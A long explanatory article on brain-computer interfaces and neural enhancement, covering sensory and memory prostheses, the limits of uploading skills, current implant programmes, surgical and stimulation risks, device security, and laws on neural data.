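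One reason for the blur is that current spreads. It weakens roughly with the square of the distance, so reaching cells twice as far away takes about four times as much current. More current makes the spot brighter but also larger, and if two electrodes are close enough to drive many of the same cells, their spots can merge. Electrodes that penetrate the cortex have less of this problem than those on its surface. They need a few tens of microamps or less, while surface electrodes need milliamps, according to *Multichannel stimulation module as a tool for animal studies*.

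Confining the current perfectly wouldn't solve the problem, because neighbouring cells respond to different things. Zheng and Meister estimate that each half square millimetre of primary visual cortex contains about 100,000 neurons. Some respond when their patch of the scene gets brighter and others when it gets darker, and each responds most strongly to edges at a particular angle. A bright vertical line activates a particular selection of these cells, but an electrode activates whichever cells are close to it, a combination that no real image would produce.

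Receptive fields also set a minimum size for the spot, because a finer electrode can't make them smaller. In Fine and Boynton's model, their spread along the longer axis is 0.16 degrees at the centre of gaze and 0.96 degrees at a point 10 degrees away. Fine and Boynton conclude that, for the foreseeable future, the organisation of the cortex will limit the quality of artificial vision more than engineering will. Their model is optimistic in one respect, since it leaves out how the response fades when stimulation continues for several seconds.

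Engineers can sometimes avoid the blur by using a code or changing the timing of the stimulation. One early prototype used six electrodes to present braille, whose letters are patterns of up to six dots, and the user read them with 73 to 85 per cent accuracy, according to *Playing the electric light orchestra*. In 2020 Michael Beauchamp and colleagues stimulated electrodes one after another so that the spot of light traced a shape, as a finger can trace a letter on a palm. Participants recognised up to 86 shapes a minute. That would be 6.7 bits per second if each shape had been one of 26 equally likely letters, but the true rate was lower because participants chose from smaller sets.

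### Hearing

The cochlear implant is the most successful device for putting information into the nervous system, and more than a million people have received one. A microphone picks up sound, a processor divides it into frequency bands, and a row of electrodes in the inner ear, usually 12 to 22, stimulates the auditory nerve. Adults who lost their hearing after learning to speak can often follow most sentences in a quiet room, and many can use a telephone. Those who can are taking in conversation at roughly the rate people produce it, about 13 bits per second. Most still hear worse than people with healthy ears, especially in noise or when listening to music.

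Cochlear implants also provide some of the clearest evidence that extra electrodes bring diminishing returns. In 2001 Lendra Friesen and colleagues varied the number of active electrodes in implant users. Speech recognition improved up to about eight electrodes and then levelled off. When people with normal hearing listened to speech that a computer had reduced to a few frequency bands, they kept improving up to about 20 bands. The usual explanation is that current spreads through the fluid of the inner ear, so neighbouring electrodes stimulate many of the same nerve fibres. Cochlear implants succeed in large part because speech remains intelligible with very little detail.

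### Sight through the retina

Zheng and Meister use retinal implants as an example of what goes wrong when engineers try to restore a whole sense. In some forms of blindness, the light-sensitive cells die but the nerve fibres leading to the brain survive. Several companies tried to stimulate the surviving cells with signals from a camera. After decades of work, Zheng and Meister write, every recipient was still legally blind and the main companies had gone out of business. The two researchers would prefer a computer that describes the scene aloud, because people use so little of what they see.

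A more recent trial weakens this verdict. *Vision Restoration with the PRIMA System in Geographic Atrophy Due to AMD* (Holz, Le Mer and colleagues, 2025) reports on 38 people, with an average age of 79, who had lost their central vision to macular degeneration. Surgeons placed a chip two millimetres square under the damaged part of the retina. Glasses with a camera project the image onto the chip in near-infrared light, which the chip's 378 pixels convert into current. At 12 months, 26 of the 32 people tested could read at least 10 more letters on an eye chart than before surgery. That is 81 per cent of those tested, or 68 per cent of all 38 if those who missed the test count as failures. The average gain was about 25 letters, and the largest was 59.

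Some of this gain came from the camera's zoom, which participants could set as high as 12 times. Without zoom, their average acuity was 20/417, meaning they had to be 20 feet away to make out what a healthy eye can see from 417 feet. The usual American threshold for legal blindness is 20/200. With zoom, the best participants could read print equivalent to 20/42. Holz and colleagues note that ordinary magnifying aids typically add about 12 letters, so the chip probably contributes substantially to the gain. How much is unknown, because the trial had no control group using magnification alone. Science Corporation, which makes the system, also designed the study and analysed the data.

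The benefit to participants' everyday lives was less clear than the improvement in their test scores. Twenty-seven of the 32 said they could read letters, numbers or words at home with the device, but a questionnaire about how poor vision affected their lives showed no change. Holz and colleagues say the trial was too small to detect a difference on the questionnaire and that its questions may not suit people with such poor sight. According to Retinal Physician's *prima implant shows clinical potential* (2026), acuity of around 20/400 may limit the implant's practical use.

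The trial suggests that the earlier devices failed partly because of their design. The best-known of them, Argus II, stimulated passing nerve fibres from other parts of the retina, which distorted the image. The best acuity reported with it was about 20/1,260. PRIMA stimulates cells at an earlier stage and leaves the rest of the retina to process their signals. Its users' acuity without zoom matched the limit set by the size of the pixels, so engineering still appears to be the limit in this part of the visual system, and smaller pixels might well give sharper sight.

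A computer that describes the scene aloud could identify a person at the door sooner than many of these users could, but listening to a description is a poor substitute for watching someone's expression change or glancing around a room. The listener has to ask for each detail or hope that the computer picks the right one. PRIMA restores a little of the ability to look around for oneself, in a small part of the visual field.

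### Sight through the cortex

People whose eyes or optic nerves no longer work need an implant further along the visual pathway. *Review of brain-computer interface technology in ophthalmology* (2026) describes a 57-year-old woman who had been completely blind for 16 years and received an array of 96 electrodes in her visual cortex. Stimulation through 88 of them produced phosphenes, and electrodes only 0.4 millimetres apart could produce separate spots of light. After training, she recognised some letters, such as I, L, C, V and O, and located objects correctly in every test. Surgeons removed the array after six months, as planned.

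These results are evidence that artificial sight is possible, but it is still far from normal vision. Today's cortical implants produce fewer than 100 phosphenes, according to *A novel simulation paradigm utilising MRI-derived phosphene maps for cortical prosthetic vision*. *Modulating Brain Activity with Invasive Brain–Computer Interface* describes work in monkeys that went further, using 1,024 electrodes in two visual areas.

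One participant in a similar trial had been blind for more than three years because of damage to both optic nerves. After researchers began stimulating his visual cortex, he regained some sight through his own eyes, enough to perceive light and movement and to read large characters, according to *The unexpected sight* (2026). A single case can't establish that the stimulation caused the improvement, but it raises the possibility that current can change how a brain uses the signals it already receives.

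Neuralink's Blindsight, which would send images from a camera in a pair of glasses to the visual cortex, has no human results yet. In June 2025 a company engineer reported that an implanted monkey had responded to artificial visual stimuli about two-thirds of the time, according to Clubic's *Elon Musk promet de rendre la vue aux aveugles*. Musk had said in March 2025 that a person would receive the implant by the end of the year, but that didn't happen. In early December 2026, Infobae's *Elon Musk confirma que “pronto” llegará el chip cerebral de Neuralink* reported that he was promising the first implant "soon", without giving a date or naming a patient. The US Food and Drug Administration has designated Blindsight a "breakthrough device", which can speed up its review, but IBTimes UK's *'Superhuman Capabilities'* notes that the designation doesn't establish that the device is safe or effective.

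Musk says the first users' sight will be like Atari graphics. He expects later versions to exceed natural vision in resolution and to show infrared, ultraviolet and radar. He also promises sight to people blind from birth. This is a harder problem because a visual cortex that has never received images develops differently and often takes on other functions, such as processing touch or language.

### Touch and new senses

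Stimulation can also produce a sense of touch. In 2021 Sharlene Flesher and colleagues tested a man paralysed by a spinal cord injury who controlled a robotic arm through electrodes in his motor cortex. Other electrodes, in the area that normally receives touch from the hand, gave him sensations when the robot's fingers touched an object. His median time to pick up and move objects fell from 20.9 seconds without this feedback to 10.2 seconds with it, mainly because he spent less time trying to grasp them. He was still slower than most people are with their own hands.

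The added signal conveyed little more than which finger had touched something and how firmly. It helped so much because it arrived exactly when he needed it and gave him information that was hard to judge by eye. So the timing and relevance of a signal can matter more for controlling a body than the number of bits it carries.

Animals can also learn to use signals that their species doesn't naturally sense. In 2013 Eric Thomson and colleagues at Duke University attached an infrared detector to rats' heads and connected it to electrodes in the part of the cortex that processes touch from the whiskers. After about a month of training, the rats could find a source of infrared light. This is enhancement in the strict sense, since healthy rats can't sense infrared light. But people can already see infrared with goggles that translate it into visible light. To improve on goggles, a cortical implant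 would have to convey the signal better than a screen does, and no experiment in people has shown that it can.

### Strengthening memories as they form

Memory implants target the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain that people need to form new memories of events. Theodore Berger, Dong Song, Robert Hampson and colleagues treat it as a circuit in which one group of cells, called CA3, sends signals to another, CA1. They fit a model that predicts CA1 firing from CA3 firing, using trials where the subject remembers correctly. An implant can then stimulate CA1 in the predicted pattern. The researchers tested this in rats after damaging the connection between the two groups of cells. A chip that stimulated CA1 in this way raised the rats' success on a memory task from under 50 per cent to over 90, according to *Memory Prosthesis*.

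Hampson, Song and colleagues reported the first human test in 2018. The participants were epilepsy patients whose doctors had already placed electrodes in the hippocampus. They looked at an image and later picked it out from several others. When they received stimulation patterns based on their own brain activity while viewing the images, their scores rose by 37 per cent on a test of short-term memory, and by 35 per cent when the delay was as long as 75 minutes. These gains are relative, so someone who would have remembered 40 images out of 100 would remember about 55. *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks* notes that random stimulation of the same strength and frequency did significantly worse than the model's patterns, so the benefit didn't come merely from adding current.

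In *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, Roeder, She and colleagues (2024) tried to strengthen memories of particular kinds of things, whereas the 2018 system didn't depend on what the image showed. They recorded from 14 epilepsy patients while the patients viewed images of animals, buildings, plants, tools and vehicles. For each patient and category, they computed a fixed four-second stimulation pattern, leaving out anything the categories had in common. In a later session, they delivered the matching pattern while the patient looked at an image, and afterwards tested whether the patient recognised the image.

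The results were modest. Memory improved significantly in about 15 per cent of the combinations of patient and category and got significantly worse in 7 or 8 per cent, for a total of 22.4 per cent. With so many comparisons, chance would produce some significant results. Patients with impaired memory who received stimulation on both sides of the brain did better. Their memory changed in 37.9 per cent of combinations, with more than four improvements for each decline.

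Nearly all the improvements occurred in that group. Half of the 14 patients had intact memory, and they gained very little. Three of them had electrodes on only one side, which may be part of the reason, and people who already remember most of the images have less room to improve. Even so, the experiment is not evidence that the device would lift a good memory above its normal level. Roeder and colleagues acknowledge that their patterns were not accurate enough to improve memory consistently, and *Advances in neuroprostheses* describes work on memory implants as "still largely exploratory".

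Simpler methods, which deliver pulses at a fixed frequency without imitating any neural pattern, have had mixed results. In 2012 Nanthia Suthana and colleagues stimulated the entorhinal region, the main gateway to the hippocampus, in seven epilepsy patients who were learning their way around a virtual town. The patients later found places more quickly if they had learned them during stimulation. In 2016 Joshua Jacobs and colleagues stimulated the same region and the hippocampus in 49 patients, using both spatial and verbal tasks, and found that stimulation made memory worse. The second study used different electrodes and tasks, so it wasn't an exact replication, but it was seven times as large. A trial of deep brain stimulation in 42 people with mild Alzheimer's disease, also published in 2016, found no significant benefit on its main measures of cognition after 12 months.

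### Attention and self-control

Alik Widge and colleagues have used stimulation to improve cognitive control, the ability to hold back a habitual response and follow the task. In 2019 they reported results from 14 people who had received deep brain stimulators for severe depression or obsessive-compulsive disorder. The participants saw three numbers, two of them the same, and had to press the key matching the value of the odd one out, even when its position suggested a different key. They answered tens of milliseconds faster with the stimulator on than with it off, without making more errors.

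In a later study, Ishita Basu, Widge and colleagues found a similar gain in epilepsy patients, and repeating the result in people with a different diagnosis makes it more convincing. The gain was larger when software detected lapses in control and stimulated the brain only at those times. But the improvement is a small fraction of the second or so that such a response takes, and neither study compared the stimulated patients' speed with that of healthy people.

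Larger effects have appeared in people with more to regain. In 2023, in a small feasibility study, Nicholas Schiff and colleagues stimulated the thalamus, a hub deep in the brain, in five people with lasting problems after serious head injuries. Their speed on a test of switching between numbers and letters improved by 15 to 52 per cent, which was a recovery of lost ability.

### Could an implant upload knowledge?

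In all of these experiments, the person still had to look at the image or do the task. Uploading would mean gaining a memory without having the experience. An ordinary reader takes about seven hours to read a book of 100,000 words, so an implant that could put its contents into memory in a minute would be an enhancement even for someone with perfect eyesight.

Individual neurons don't have the same meaning in every brain, whereas computers can exchange a file because they interpret its bits the same way. Which cells take part in a memory depends on a person's wiring and on what they already know. One person may link "Lisbon" to a street map, and another may link it to a former colleague. Roeder and colleagues had to compute each pattern from the patient's own recordings and delivered it to that same patient.

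The brain is thought to keep most of its long-term memories in the strengths of the connections between neurons, which stimulation also doesn't set directly. Stimulation makes cells fire, and the brain's own rules then determine whether and how the connections change. Zheng and Meister estimate that specifying the strength of all 10¹⁴ or so connections would take about 50 terabytes. A person who took in 10 bits every second for 100 years without sleeping would acquire less than 4 gigabytes. If these estimates are roughly right, brains have thousands of times more room than they need and could store the same fact in an enormous number of ways. Anyone uploading a fact would have to find a way to store it that fits one particular brain and doesn't disturb the memories that share the same connections.

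An experiment with rats complicates the claim that brains have no common format. In *Donor/recipient enhancement of memory in rat hippocampus* (2013), researchers recorded patterns of hippocampal activity from trained rats and used them to stimulate rats that had never experienced the task's longer delays. The recipients' performance improved. Some features of the hippocampal code must be similar enough across rats for one rat's patterns to help another. Neuralink similarly found that a decoder model from one participant could help another.

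The experiment fell far short of transferring knowledge. Rats in this kind of task typically have to remember which of two levers they just pressed, which is one bit of information. The recipients also had to be able to do the task before a better memory of the last lever could help them. It is plausible that brains have common patterns for simple, widely shared distinctions, but the experiment gives no reason to expect a common pattern for the contents of a book.

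### Why a skill is harder to copy than a file

Jiang sets aside factual knowledge and focuses on physical skills, where he thinks the difficulty is already clear. If an implant could copy the activity of a concert pianist's cortex into a beginner's, the commands would suit the pianist's finger lengths, muscle strength and sense of touch, and the beginner's hands would respond differently. The pianist also adjusts each movement when the previous note was too loud or too late. The recorded commands would include those adjustments, which would not match the beginner's mistakes.

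Riding a bicycle depends even more on feedback. A learner wobbles, feels the wobble and steers to correct it, and over many repetitions the brain learns to predict how the learner's body will behave on that bicycle. Jiang therefore distinguishes the neural state that an observer could record after training from the process that fits a brain to its body and surroundings. A device might reproduce part of that state, but the fitting process takes time and movement.

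Jiang makes a strong case against instant skill but doesn't rule out a partial transfer. Pianists adjust to an unfamiliar piano within minutes, which suggests that much of what they know isn't tied to exact forces and distances. They also know which notes come next and how a phrase should sound, and this knowledge doesn't depend on the length of their fingers. If an implant supplied an approximate version of the skill, the learner might only have to adjust it to their own body. Nobody has shown how to extract such a version from one brain or install it in another.

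### Could stimulation speed up learning?

Jiang accepts a more modest possibility, that stimulation could guide changes in the brain and make practice more effective. The best clinical evidence for this comes from an implant outside the brain, which stimulates the vagus nerve in the neck. In a trial that Jesse Dawson and colleagues published in 2021, 108 people with weakness in one arm after a stroke received the device and six weeks of intensive therapy. For half of them, the therapist triggered a burst of stimulation with each movement. The others received sham stimulation. The group that received real stimulation gained 5.0 points on a 66-point scale of arm function, and the sham group gained 2.4.

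That roughly doubled the benefit of the same amount of practice, although both gains were small on the scale. The pulses carried no information about how to move the arm. Animal studies suggest that they trigger the release of chemicals that make recently active connections more likely to change. Such a device needs very little bandwidth, because what the patient learns comes from their own practice.

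How quickly a brain can change may also depend on what it already does. In 2014 Patrick Sadtler and colleagues trained monkeys to move a cursor with their brain activity and then altered the decoder. The monkeys adapted within hours if the new decoder required combinations of activity their neurons already produced, but struggled if it required unfamiliar ones. The same group later found that monkeys could learn some unfamiliar combinations over several days. Jiang cites the 2014 study to support the idea of faster learning through BCIs. But the researchers only recorded neurons and did not stimulate them, so the study is better evidence of a constraint that any attempt to install a new skill would face.

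Researchers have tested healthy people mostly with weak currents applied through the scalp. In 2009, Janine Reis and colleagues found that volunteers learned to control a cursor by squeezing a sensor better when they received this stimulation during five days of practice. But in 2015, Jared Horvath and colleagues pooled studies of single sessions in healthy adults and found no reliable effect on thinking or memory. An implant delivers a stronger and more precise current, so these results don't establish what it could do.

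No implant has yet been shown to raise general intelligence in a healthy person. General intelligence is the common factor that psychologists infer because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. The studies of memory and cognitive control tested patients on a few tasks. Roeder and colleagues' experiment came closest to testing enhancement, because some of its patients had intact memory. A proper trial would give healthy volunteers a broad set of unfamiliar problems with the stimulation on and off, without telling them which was which, because practice and expectation also raise scores.

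## How close are implants for healthy people, and at what risk?

No one has run such a trial with an implant, because surgeons place long-term BCIs almost only in people with a serious illness or injury. The best-known exception is Phil Kennedy, an American neurologist who had built one of the first speech implants and wanted recordings from someone who could still talk. In 2014 he paid surgeons in Belize to put electrodes in his own healthy brain. He woke up unable to speak, but recovered. He recorded his brain activity for some weeks, until surgeons had to remove the electronics because the wound would not close.

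### Who has an implant now

Xing, Zhang and Tu (2026), in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, cite one review that found 67 people in long-term trials between 1998 and 2023, and another with wider criteria that found 214. Neuralink has since passed 30 participants, according to a November 25, 2026 announcement reported in Silverman's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*. Bloomberg's *China approves first brain-computer interface product for commercial use* reports that the Chinese company Neuracle has tested its NEO implant in 36 people. Adding these two groups to the narrower count gives about 130. Including smaller programmes would raise the total, but probably not beyond the low hundreds.

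| Implant | Position of the electrodes | People | Purpose | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrainGate | In the cortex | 14 by 2021 | Computer control after paralysis | Research trial |
| Neuralink | In the cortex | More than 30 | Computer control, speech | Cleared for a US pivotal trial |
| Synchron | In a vein beside motor cortex | 10 with the first version | Computer control | Trials of the second version paused |
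| NEO | Outside the brain's tough outer membrane | 36 in trials | Grasping after spinal injury | On sale in China |
| Paradromics | In the cortex | First participant | Speech | Early trial |

Paradromics is the most recent entrant. Its first trial participant is a 68-year-old woman from Michigan whose motor neuron disease makes her speech hard to understand, according to News India Times' *She lost her voice*. Her operation took four hours.

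In June, Synchron was preparing a pivotal trial for 2026, according to Tech Times' *Synchron Brain Implant Targets 2026 Pivotal Trial for First FDA-Approved BCI*. A pivotal trial is the large study that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires before a company can sell a device like this. By November, Synchron had paused even its smaller trials because of a fault in the cable that carries signals away from the implant, according to Infobae's *Synchron, rival de Neuralink, frenó las pruebas de su implante cerebral* (2026), which draws on reporting by WIRED. The company said it had found no safety problem.

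NEO is the only one of these devices that a regulator has approved for sale. China's National Medical Products Administration approved it on March 13, 2026. The approval covers people aged 18 to 60 with certain spinal cord injuries in the neck, who can't grasp with their hands but can still partly move their upper arms (ECNS's *China approves world's first invasive BCI medical device*, 2026). The decoder drives an air-powered glove that closes the user's fingers. State media report that every trial participant's grasp improved to some degree, and that one man could drink from a cup unaided for the first time since his injury (People's Daily's *China approves world's first implantable brain-computer interface for medical use*). A surgeon in Shanghai implanted the first commercial unit on July 13.

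Chinese officials call NEO the world's first approved implantable brain-computer interface. The claim holds for implants that turn intentions into commands, but deep brain stimulators for tremor have been on sale since the 1990s. In the United States, regulators cleared Precision Neuroscience's thin sheet of electrodes in 2025 to stay on the surface of the brain for up to 30 days. No company is allowed to sell Americans a permanent implant for controlling a computer yet.

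China's government has made BCIs one of six priority "future industries" in its latest five-year plan. Health insurance officials gave NEO a billing code within a week of its approval, according to ECNS's *China leads the world in invasive BCI products* (2026). StairMed, whose implant resembles Neuralink's, planned to implant 40 more patients in 2026. In July, the regulator chose a flexible implant from another Shanghai company, NeuroXess, for fast-track review (Qi, 2026, *China's first subdural flexible implantable BCI gains fast-track approval pathway*). All these programmes are for treatment. *China's BCI Tech Steps Out of the Lab* (Liu Qiyu, 2026) reports that most Chinese BCI companies are still doing research, clinical trials or early medical work, and have yet to show reliable benefits at an acceptable cost.

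### Neuralink's timetable

Neuralink says it wants healthy customers. Contrary Research, which writes reports for investors, says the company will explore voluntary implants for enhancement once it has shown that its implants are consistently safe in patients. In September 2025, Neuralink's president, DJ Seo, predicted that a healthy person would receive an implant within about three or four years.

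Neuralink's earlier dates have mostly slipped. In 2017 Musk told Tim Urban that people without disabilities could be using the technology in eight to ten years, a period that ends in 2027. In 2019 he hoped to implant a first patient by the end of 2020, but the first implant took place in January 2024. In mid-2024 he hoped to reach the "high single digits" of patients that year, but the company implanted three, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026).

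Musk promised high-volume production and almost entirely automated surgery in 2026, according to LatestLY's *Elon Musk's Neuralink Reaches 21 Global Trial Participants*. A robot already sews in the threads, but a surgeon still opens the skull. Neuralink had 21 participants in late January and "30+" in late November. If the latter number is close to 30, the company added about one participant a month. Press reports from July 2025 said Neuralink told investors to expect 2,000 operations a year by 2029 and 20,000 a year by 2031.

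In November, the FDA allowed Neuralink to begin its pivotal trial, called LINK. People with ALS may be eligible. The company hasn't said how many people will take part or when the trial will end, and Silverman points out that a successful trial wouldn't automatically let Neuralink sell the implant.

Musk's condition for offering implants to healthy people was that thousands of patients first use them safely for years. Neuralink projects that it will have thousands of users in about 2030. With several years of follow-up after that, the first ordinary healthy customer would get an implant in the mid-2030s. A single healthy volunteer could get one earlier, as Seo expects, if the company relaxed Musk's condition.

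### Bleeding, infection and seizures

The most detailed safety record comes from BrainGate, the academic trial that began in 2004. Rubin, Ajiboye and colleagues (2023), in *Interim Safety Profile From the Feasibility Study*, followed 14 people for a total of 12,203 days, or about 33 years. They counted 68 harmful events related to the device, of which six were serious, or about one serious event for every five and a half years of use. About half of the events were skin problems around the incision or the metal connector that passes through the scalp. Nobody had an infection inside the skull, and no one died or became permanently more disabled because of the device.

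Some participants survived frightening medical episodes. One had a small bleed around an array and two seizures four days later. Another had a seizure after missing two doses of preventive medicine. Both had earlier brain injuries, which probably raised their risk. A third man went into continuous seizures more than 18 months after surgery. Doctors needed several days to stop them and never found the cause. A fourth developed a blood clot in the lung after doctors stopped his blood thinners for the operation.

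Fourteen people are too few to reveal much about the risk of rare disasters, even though none has died or been permanently injured. If each person had a 19 per cent chance of permanent harm, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance that all 14 would escape it (0.81^14 ≈ 0.05). As a rule of thumb, if n people all avoid an event, the true risk is unlikely to be higher than 3/n. Showing that the risk is below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 people with no cases, which is a good argument for Musk's own figure of thousands.

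More data exist for electrodes that rest on the brain's surface. Drawing on earlier research, *Advancing stroke rehabilitation* gives an infection risk of about 1 to 3 per cent, symptomatic bleeding in up to 4 per cent, and lasting neurological damage in under 1 per cent. Xing and colleagues caution that surface electrodes for epilepsy patients usually stay in for a much shorter time than a BCI would, so complication rates from those patients may not apply to BCIs.

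Implants placed through a vein put the blood vessel at risk instead. In an early Synchron trial with four implanted people, scans after a year showed no clots or blockages in the vein, and the only harms were mild, such as bruising. Participants took two anti-clotting drugs for three months, then aspirin for the rest of the year. A healthy buyer would also have to take these drugs, which make bleeding more likely.

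Electrical stimulation adds its own risks. Xing and colleagues describe five people who received current in the touch area of the cortex over 2 to 10 years. On 53 occasions, a sensation continued after the current stopped, once for more than nine minutes, though none was painful. The current needed to produce a sensation rose by an average of 3.67 microamps a year, so a device that works well at first may need stronger pulses later. The researchers used short, supervised sessions, while an always-on memory or vision implant would deliver far more stimulation.

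### How long the signal lasts

Scar tissue, damaged materials and small movements of the brain can all gradually weaken a recording. Many of Arbaugh's threads came loose much sooner, within weeks of his operation, and The Wall Street Journal put the share at about 85 per cent. Neuralink then changed its surgical methods, and says that the signal improved in 18 of the next 20 participants. By its own count, it has had no serious device-related adverse events. That count evidently leaves out Arbaugh's retracted threads, which made his implant work less well but did him no medical harm.

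The older BrainGate arrays have lasted surprisingly well. Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of intracortical microelectrode arrays in people with implanted brain–computer interfaces*, followed 20 arrays in 14 people for up to 7.3 years. On average, 35.6 per cent of electrodes picked up individual neurons, and this share fell by only 7 percentage points over the recording period, according to Infobae's *Implantes cerebrales en personas con parálisis siguieron captando señales* (2026). Of 14 arrays tested for decoding, 11 gave useful information throughout. But three of the 20 lost much of their signal in the first year, and the risk of such an early loss would matter as much as the average to someone considering an elective implant.

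Seven years is also a short time for a healthy 30-year-old. Vance writes that Arbaugh knew that, as the first recipient, he was getting the worst implant Neuralink would ever make. Customers who wanted a better model every few years would need repeated brain surgery. The BrainGate researchers removed arrays from five people who had carried them for more than a year. In one case, a piece of tissue about 5 millimetres square, including some of the cortex, came away with the array. In another, the brain's covering had stuck so firmly that the surgeon judged it unsafe to look for the full length of two fine wires. Neither person suffered noticeable effects. *Multifunctional material platforms for neural interfaces*, a review of electrode materials, warns that removing implants after long use can tear tissue or cause bleeding, and that the industry has no agreed procedure for removal.

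### Why the same risk means something different in a healthy person

Before his operation, Arbaugh used a computer by tapping the screen with a stick held in his mouth. He told Vance that his one worry was how much it would hurt his mother if something went wrong. Moving a cursor by thought let him play games and send messages again, and gave him back some independence.

Today's implants are no faster than a practised hand or ordinary speech, so a healthy user would gain almost nothing in speed. If the operation had a 1 in 200 chance of causing a disability as bad as losing 20 years of active life, the average loss would be a tenth of a year, or about 580 waking hours. An implant that saved ten minutes a day would take nearly ten years to make up for this, not counting the operation, the recovery or any replacement.

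Healthy people also have more to lose from the same injury. BrainGate's surgeons place arrays in the part of motor cortex that controls the hand, in people whose hands barely move. If removing an array damages a few square millimetres there, these patients may notice no change, but the same damage could affect a pianist's or surgeon's working hand. BrainGate's reassuring results therefore can't simply be applied to people without paralysis.

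A healthy person could still, in principle, rationally choose an implant. Adults accept the risks of cosmetic surgery, and living kidney donors undergo a major operation that has no medical benefit for them. If an implant made someone several times as productive, a 1 in 200 risk might seem reasonable to them. At present, though, healthy people have no benefit to weigh against the risk.

### What a regulator would need to see

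US law counts products meant to affect the structure or function of the body as medical devices, so an enhancement implant would need the FDA's approval even though it treated no disease. The agency asks for reasonable assurance that a device is safe and effective, and weighs probable benefit against probable harm. Its guidance on implanted BCIs covers only patients with paralysis or a lost limb.

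When the FDA approved two companies' silicone breast implants for cosmetic use in 2006, it required each company to follow about 40,000 women for ten years. Brain implants carry graver risks, so the FDA would presumably ask for at least as much. It would need to see a benefit that matters in daily life, compared with the best alternative without surgery. A fair comparison would be someone without an implant who dictates to an AI, because part of any gain might come from the AI rather than the implant. The FDA would also need data from thousands of people to detect rare harms, tests of hand movement, speech, mood and memory over many years, and proof that surgeons can remove or replace the device safely.

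Off-label use would be an easier route to implants for healthy people. American doctors may lawfully use an approved device for a purpose the FDA hasn't approved, although the maker may not promote that use. Once an implant is on sale for paralysis, a surgeon could offer it to a healthy patient. Fear of lawsuits would deter most hospitals, but a few clinics might try it. Their results would be poor evidence because nobody would be required to collect them systematically.

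### When the maker fails

More than 350 people received Argus II, a retinal implant made by the American company Second Sight. The company stopped making it in 2019, laid off most of its staff in 2020 and came close to shutting down. In 2022 Eliza Strickland and Mark Harris reported in IEEE Spectrum that users could no longer get repairs, spare parts or upgrades. One woman's implant had permanently stopped working while she was changing trains in the New York subway. Another user had trouble getting information from the company when his doctors wanted to give him an MRI scan, which can be dangerous for people with some implants.

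People can also lose a working implant if its maker collapses. Rita Leggett, an Australian with epilepsy, had an experimental implant that warned her of coming seizures. Its maker, NeuroVista, ran out of money, and surgeons removed the implant in 2013 although she wanted to keep it.

Even with good support, a person may lose the ability to control a BCI. Xing and colleagues describe a woman in the Netherlands who used one at home for almost seven years. For more than three of those years, it was the only way she could start a conversation. Her control then became unreliable, though engineers found no technical fault, and she stopped using it.

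An enhanced person would face a milder version of the same problem, since losing the implant would return them to ordinary ability. But someone who had built a career on it could lose their livelihood, and would still have hardware in their head. The industry gives some cause for concern. Synchron raised $200 million at a valuation of nearly $1 billion, and a year later it was cutting jobs while its trials were on hold. Regulators could require makers to set aside money for future care, publish the specifications another company would need for repairs, or insure against their own failure, but US law doesn't generally require any of these.

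### Attacks on the device

Attackers can target an implant with a wireless link through its radio, its software updates or the computer it controls. They might read its signals, block them or send false commands, and if the implant stimulates the brain, they might also change the current. The best-documented warnings concern other medical devices. In 2017 the FDA announced a software update for about 465,000 pacemakers because someone nearby with the right equipment could have altered their settings.

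Brain recordings can reveal private information that the user did not choose to share. In 2012 Ivan Martinovic and colleagues used a cheap headset to record people's brain responses to pictures, including bank cards, faces and digits. Familiar or relevant items tend to produce a stronger response about a third of a second after they appear. The researchers used these responses to reduce their uncertainty about private facts, such as a person's bank or the first digit of a PIN, by roughly 15 to 40 per cent compared with random guessing. Even such partial information helps a thief, and an electrode inside the skull records a much clearer signal than a headset does.

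Since 2023, US law has required companies seeking approval for connected medical devices to have a plan for finding and fixing security flaws. But if a company goes out of business, its implants may stay in people's heads for decades without another update.

### The law on neural data

Companies want brain recordings because this data improves decoders. In 2024 the Neurorights Foundation, an American advocacy group, examined the policies of 30 companies that sell brain-sensing products to consumers. It concluded that 29 of them had no meaningful limits on their access to customers' neural data.

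In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, the broadest international text on the subject. The Recommendation calls for explicit consent and full transparency, advises against non-medical use in children and young people, and warns employers against using the technology to monitor productivity. It isn't binding, so it protects people only where governments write its principles into law.

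Chile acted earlier, amending its constitution in 2021 to require that the law protect brain activity and the information drawn from it. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had championed the change, then bought a headset from the American company Emotiv. He complained that Emotiv would keep his brain data for research even if he closed his account. In August 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ruled for him and ordered the company to delete his data.

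US states that regulate neural data have mostly done so by adding it to their existing privacy laws. Colorado did this in 2024, and similar rules took effect in California in January 2025, in Montana in October 2025 and in Connecticut on July 1, 2026. The laws differ in what they cover. California's includes measurements of nerves anywhere in the body, which would include data from a wristband that detects signals on their way to the fingers, while Connecticut's is limited to the brain and spinal cord. Colorado's covers only data that someone uses, or intends to use, to identify a person, so it might not apply to a company that studied a customer's attention without trying to identify them.

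These state privacy laws apply more readily to consumer headsets than to today's implants, because they usually exempt data from medical care and clinical trials. People in Neuralink's trials depend mainly on medical research rules and their consent forms for protection. The state laws might cover a healthy person who bought an implant as a consumer product, but they mostly regulate consent and let people limit certain uses of their data. A customer has little real choice about consent if the implant won't work until they agree. At the federal level, three senators introduced the MIND Act in September 2025. It would direct the Federal Trade Commission to study neural data and recommend protections, but would not itself create any.

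In June 2026, China's regulator issued principles for classifying BCI devices. According to *China releases world’s first AI-enabled brain-computer interface medical device standard* (Du and Li, 2026), in September it approved a standard for how AI-based BCIs collect, label, store and give access to brain data, which takes effect on September 1, 2027. The standard mainly covers data quality, and good-quality data can still be misused.

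### Would enhancement stay voluntary?

Consent to an implant may not be fully voluntary if people who refuse one lose their jobs to people who accept. The President's Council on Bioethics, which advised George W. Bush, raised this worry about enhancement in general in *Beyond Therapy* (2003).

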